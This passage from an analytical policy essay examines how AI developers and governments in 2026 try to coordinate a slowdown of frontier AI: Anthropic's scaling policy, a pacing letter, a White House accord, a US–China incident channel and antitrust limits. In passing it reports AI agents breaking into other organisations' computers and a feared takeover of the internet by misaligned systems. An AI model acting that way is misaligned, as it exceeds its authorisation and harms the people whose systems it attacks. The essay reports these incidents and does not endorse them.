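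| Fee-charging intermediary | The research fund has time to grow | Too late to fund much research, and few future deals to lose |
| Threat of sabotage | States have little reason to attack and can still agree on rules | The motive is strongest, but so is the risk of war |
| Conditional commitments | Developers have future rounds to protect | A cheat may not need another round |
| Joint project | No developer has to give up a large lead | A merger of the two leaders helps most, but the one in front has the least reason to agree |

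Most of these arrangements therefore need to be in place early, when the danger seems remote and developers may see little reason to make sacrifices for them. Sabotage is the main exception, since it doesn't need the consent of the developer that is about to win. Developers could make some promises harder to break by carrying them out in advance. For instance, companies might exchange shares now, so that each already owned part of whatever the others later earned. That would protect the losers unless the winner became powerful enough to ignore the courts.

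## What have AI developers and governments agreed so far?

By early December 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies had called several times for a slower race. But no law required them to slow down, and no published agreement committed any two of them to do so together. They had issued statements of support, made promises for their own companies and signed one voluntary accord at the White House. A company deciding whether to slow down needs to know how far it can rely on each of these.

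### A pause that depends on the lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

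A rival could overtake a developer that kept the old pledge, which is the weakness of any unconditional promise in a prisoner's dilemma. The new version removes that weakness but applies only when a developer is far enough ahead to lose little by pausing. If two developers with this policy were a month apart, neither would have to pause, however dangerous their systems were. The policy also does not reward a rival's restraint. If a rival stopped while Anthropic carried on, the policy would give Anthropic a reason to stop only after it had gained the large lead that the rival would fear.

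Anthropic judges for itself how large its lead is, and it can rewrite the policy again. It has said separately that it expects it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That statement is closer to a reciprocal offer, but it doesn't specify terms for a rival to accept.

### From a letter to a matching promise

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request for "an international effort" to develop such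 tools. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and their signatures do not bind their employers.

OpenAI also supported the idea as a company. In a statement reproduced in the thezvi blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The statement gave no date and did not say how fast would be too fast, so it contained no specific commitment that OpenAI could break.

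Dario Amodei went further on 12 September. In his essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned systems might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group with greater capabilities could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

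1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

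Anthropic committed only to the first step, whether or not anyone else followed. Sam Altman agreed with the essay within hours, and the news agency ANI reported that he had promised OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period. Three days later, however, ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

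The two promises about evaluators come closest to reciprocity between rivals in this record. However, they cover only evaluators' access, so a company could keep its promise while developing as fast as it can. Anthropic's commitment is also unconditional, so it would still hold if OpenAI broke its own. Evaluators would make a later promise to slow down easier to check. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November.

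### The White House accord

The US government began discussing rules with the companies in the summer. On 4 August it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how it would regulate the most capable models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept those rules private, which annoyed smaller developers. On 29 September the government published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

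The accord is one page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it, including four "layers of controls and audits" that each company should have:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems
- An internal team that makes sure those controls work
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them too
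- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it has no legal force, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It also doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but her concern is valid because a company could choose a lenient auditor and still have all four layers.

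None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the company doesn't have to show them to its rivals. If one of the six companies that accepted these terms broke them, the others might not find out. The internal layers also depend on managers listening to safety concerns. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company months before its agents first broke into other organisations' computers.

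Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Several executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Two months later, Ya Libnan found no new laws or real enforcement.

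### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Four days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. At the end of that month, in a footnote to his second essay, Amodei welcomed the channel and the encouragement of further cooperation, but still described coordination with China as something the United States should pursue.

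A hotline could be useful without slowing anyone's AI development. If an AI system escaped from a developer in one country and attacked computers in another, a quick call might keep the second government from mistaking the accident for sabotage. Each country could also learn from the other's failures. But the hotline works only if the country that had the accident reports it, and that country may prefer to hide an accident that reveals how advanced its systems are.

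### Requests for a law

On 30 November several companies spoke out again, this time asking for rules that would bind everyone. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the law that Amodei wants. It would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to accept embedded evaluators and assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.

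The law would also limit how quickly AI could help to build its own successors. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. An extreme example shows what this would do. Suppose that the first model takes 12 months to build and that each new model halves the time needed for the next. The company would finish its fourth model after 22.5 months and every later one, however many there were, before month 24. If it had to wait three months before each new model could help, it would finish the fourth after 31.5 months and could never build more than four a year. (This assumes that work on the next model stops during the wait. A company that carried on with its older models would lose less time.)

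Finally, regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei's essay proposes no figures for those levels.

Anthropic has adopted milder versions of some of these rules. It keeps new frontier models out of research on their successors for 14 days, again with an exception for safety work. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused new frontier releases until it can better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. According to Diario TI, he presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking its word.

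The other companies asked for different things. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said developers should prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation". These positions are compatible, but they do not form a common rule. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups cooperated when they knew precisely how much they had to do, but nobody has yet quantified what pacing requires.

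### What a rival could rely on

The table sets out what each commitment would mean to a rival that was thinking of holding back.

| Commitment | Who is bound | What would be a breach | Who would notice | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February policy | Anthropic | Carrying on without adequate safeguards despite a significant lead | Anthropic itself, which judges its own lead | No fixed penalty, and the company can change the policy |
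| July letter | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, each by its own promise | Refusing or withdrawing the promised access | The evaluators | Bad publicity if they speak out |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Leaving out one of the four layers | The company's own staff, board and auditor | No penalty |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Hiding an incident from the other side | Possibly the other side's intelligence agencies | Loss of trust |
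| Anthropic's November measures | Anthropic, for as long as it chooses | Dropping them without saying so | Staff and embedded evaluators | No penalty |

AI developers already have some enforceable duties, but these do not limit how fast they develop AI. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

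### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal in themselves ("per se"). They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to delay better products looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, and good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

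In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competition law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested. The question reached the courts on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's first essay, when a plaintiff named Buist sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, over an alleged pact to slow development (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*). The filing does not prove that the pact exists, but specialists in American competition law also worried that the law might prevent a collective slowdown (Loupia, 2026, *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*).

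The law generally allows companies to slow down if each decides independently, even if each knows that the others are doing the same. It also lets them campaign together for new legislation. But rivals take a legal risk if they use the kind of arrangement that game theory supports, in which they promise each other restraint, monitor each other and punish whoever breaks the promise, because cartels work in the same way. Companies therefore have a legal reason to prefer separate pauses and public appeals, which are also the forms of restraint that a rival can rely on least.

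Several proposals would make more room for cooperation:

- Congress could create safe harbours, which would protect specified kinds of safety cooperation from competition claims.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could bring back and update their guidance, so that companies knew the agencies would judge honest safety research by the rule of reason. Lawfare notes that this would not require legislation.
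- Congress could impose the same pace on every company, as Amodei now proposes. The companies would then be obeying a law and would not need an agreement.

Guidance would be the quickest of these options, but it would not bind courts or stop private plaintiffs from suing, so it would offer little protection against a case like Buist's. Embedded evaluators are less of a problem, because each company can admit them without making an agreement with a rival. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

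Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a different structure for safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown would save the companies a great deal of money even if it made nobody safer. An exemption limited to testing methods, security and incident reports would carry less risk of abuse than one covering release dates, but it would do less to slow the race.

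### Protection for the leaders or a gift to China?

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argues that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small, specialised models cannot. The *Washington Examiner*'s *Anthropic Armageddon* had made a similar charge against an earlier Amodei essay, drawing a comparison with drug companies that design an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs.

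Amodei replies that the rules would apply only to companies at the frontier. This answers much of Sacks's objection but leaves two problems. As Ya Libnan points out, safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, and an exemption for small companies might leave those models unregulated. A young company would also bear the full burden of the rules just as it became good enough to threaten the leaders. But a rule can both protect incumbents and reduce the danger. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, having fewer competitors sometimes makes everyone safer. Delaying its own next model also hurts Anthropic and does nothing to keep a start-up out, so protection from competition cannot fully explain what the company has done.

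Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raises a different objection, according to Freedom Bunker. He thinks the regulator is the plan's weak point, because Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. An agency with the power to stop a reckless developer could also use that power to favour a friendly one. Embedded evaluators from several independent organisations would make this harder but not impossible.

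The objection about China is harder to answer, partly because of Amodei's own figures. He says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of such a lead. But in September he wrote that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. If American companies took an extra year and Chinese companies did not slow down, the lead would be gone.

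He replies that the United States should keep its controls on chip exports and restrict China's remote access to data centres, so that Chinese developers slow down whether they want to or not. He says it should also seek an agreement with China. These aims conflict to some extent, since a government denied chips may doubt that the other side wants a fair agreement. If the leader slows down, followers also have less to copy, because they learn from the leader's models, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. The lead may therefore shrink more slowly than the arithmetic implies, but how much this would slow Chinese companies is unknown.

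Amodei accepts part of the critics' case but rejects a complete halt, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. Other critics see this as the problem with his plan. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages other companies to race too, and that the safety standards it sets are still far too low. Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but believes it can also pull the others towards better practices.

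### Cooperation or separate decisions?

In August, after the first pauses, Siegler compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). He noted that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. This matters because racing drivers slow down for an official who can penalise them, and they can all see whether the others have slowed.

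Since then, the companies seem to have made most of their decisions separately. The summer's pauses followed each company's own failures, and Anthropic did not make its November delay conditional on anything a rival did. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. This broke no promise, since Hassabis had supported the direction of Amodei's plan without committing Google to a slower schedule. Release dates are a poor guide to how fast a company is training its next system, but these ones give Anthropic no evidence that Google is holding back too.

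The companies were under similar pressure from employees and investors, which could explain why they moved in the same direction. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones, according to reporting cited by Ya Libnan. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus for a share offering, and Altman said OpenAI would put off its own offering until it could make safety decisions with confidence, Basu reports.

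Amodei describes another way companies come to adopt similar practices without an agreement. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually take more interest in that practice. Competition for staff can spread good habits this way, but it works less well for slowing down, because copying a rival's six-week delay means losing ground in the race, whereas copying its use of evaluators sacrifices little.

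The clearest evidence of cooperation is Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators, followed by the six companies' agreement to meet regularly. Both could help the companies build stronger cooperation. In a repeated game, restraint works when each developer slows down because another did and would speed up again if the other cheated. Neither commitment is evidence that developers behave this way. This may be tested soon, because Anthropic plans to begin training its next model in January unless it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety. If a rival announced a comparable delay before then and let evaluators confirm it, Anthropic would have to decide whether to extend its own.
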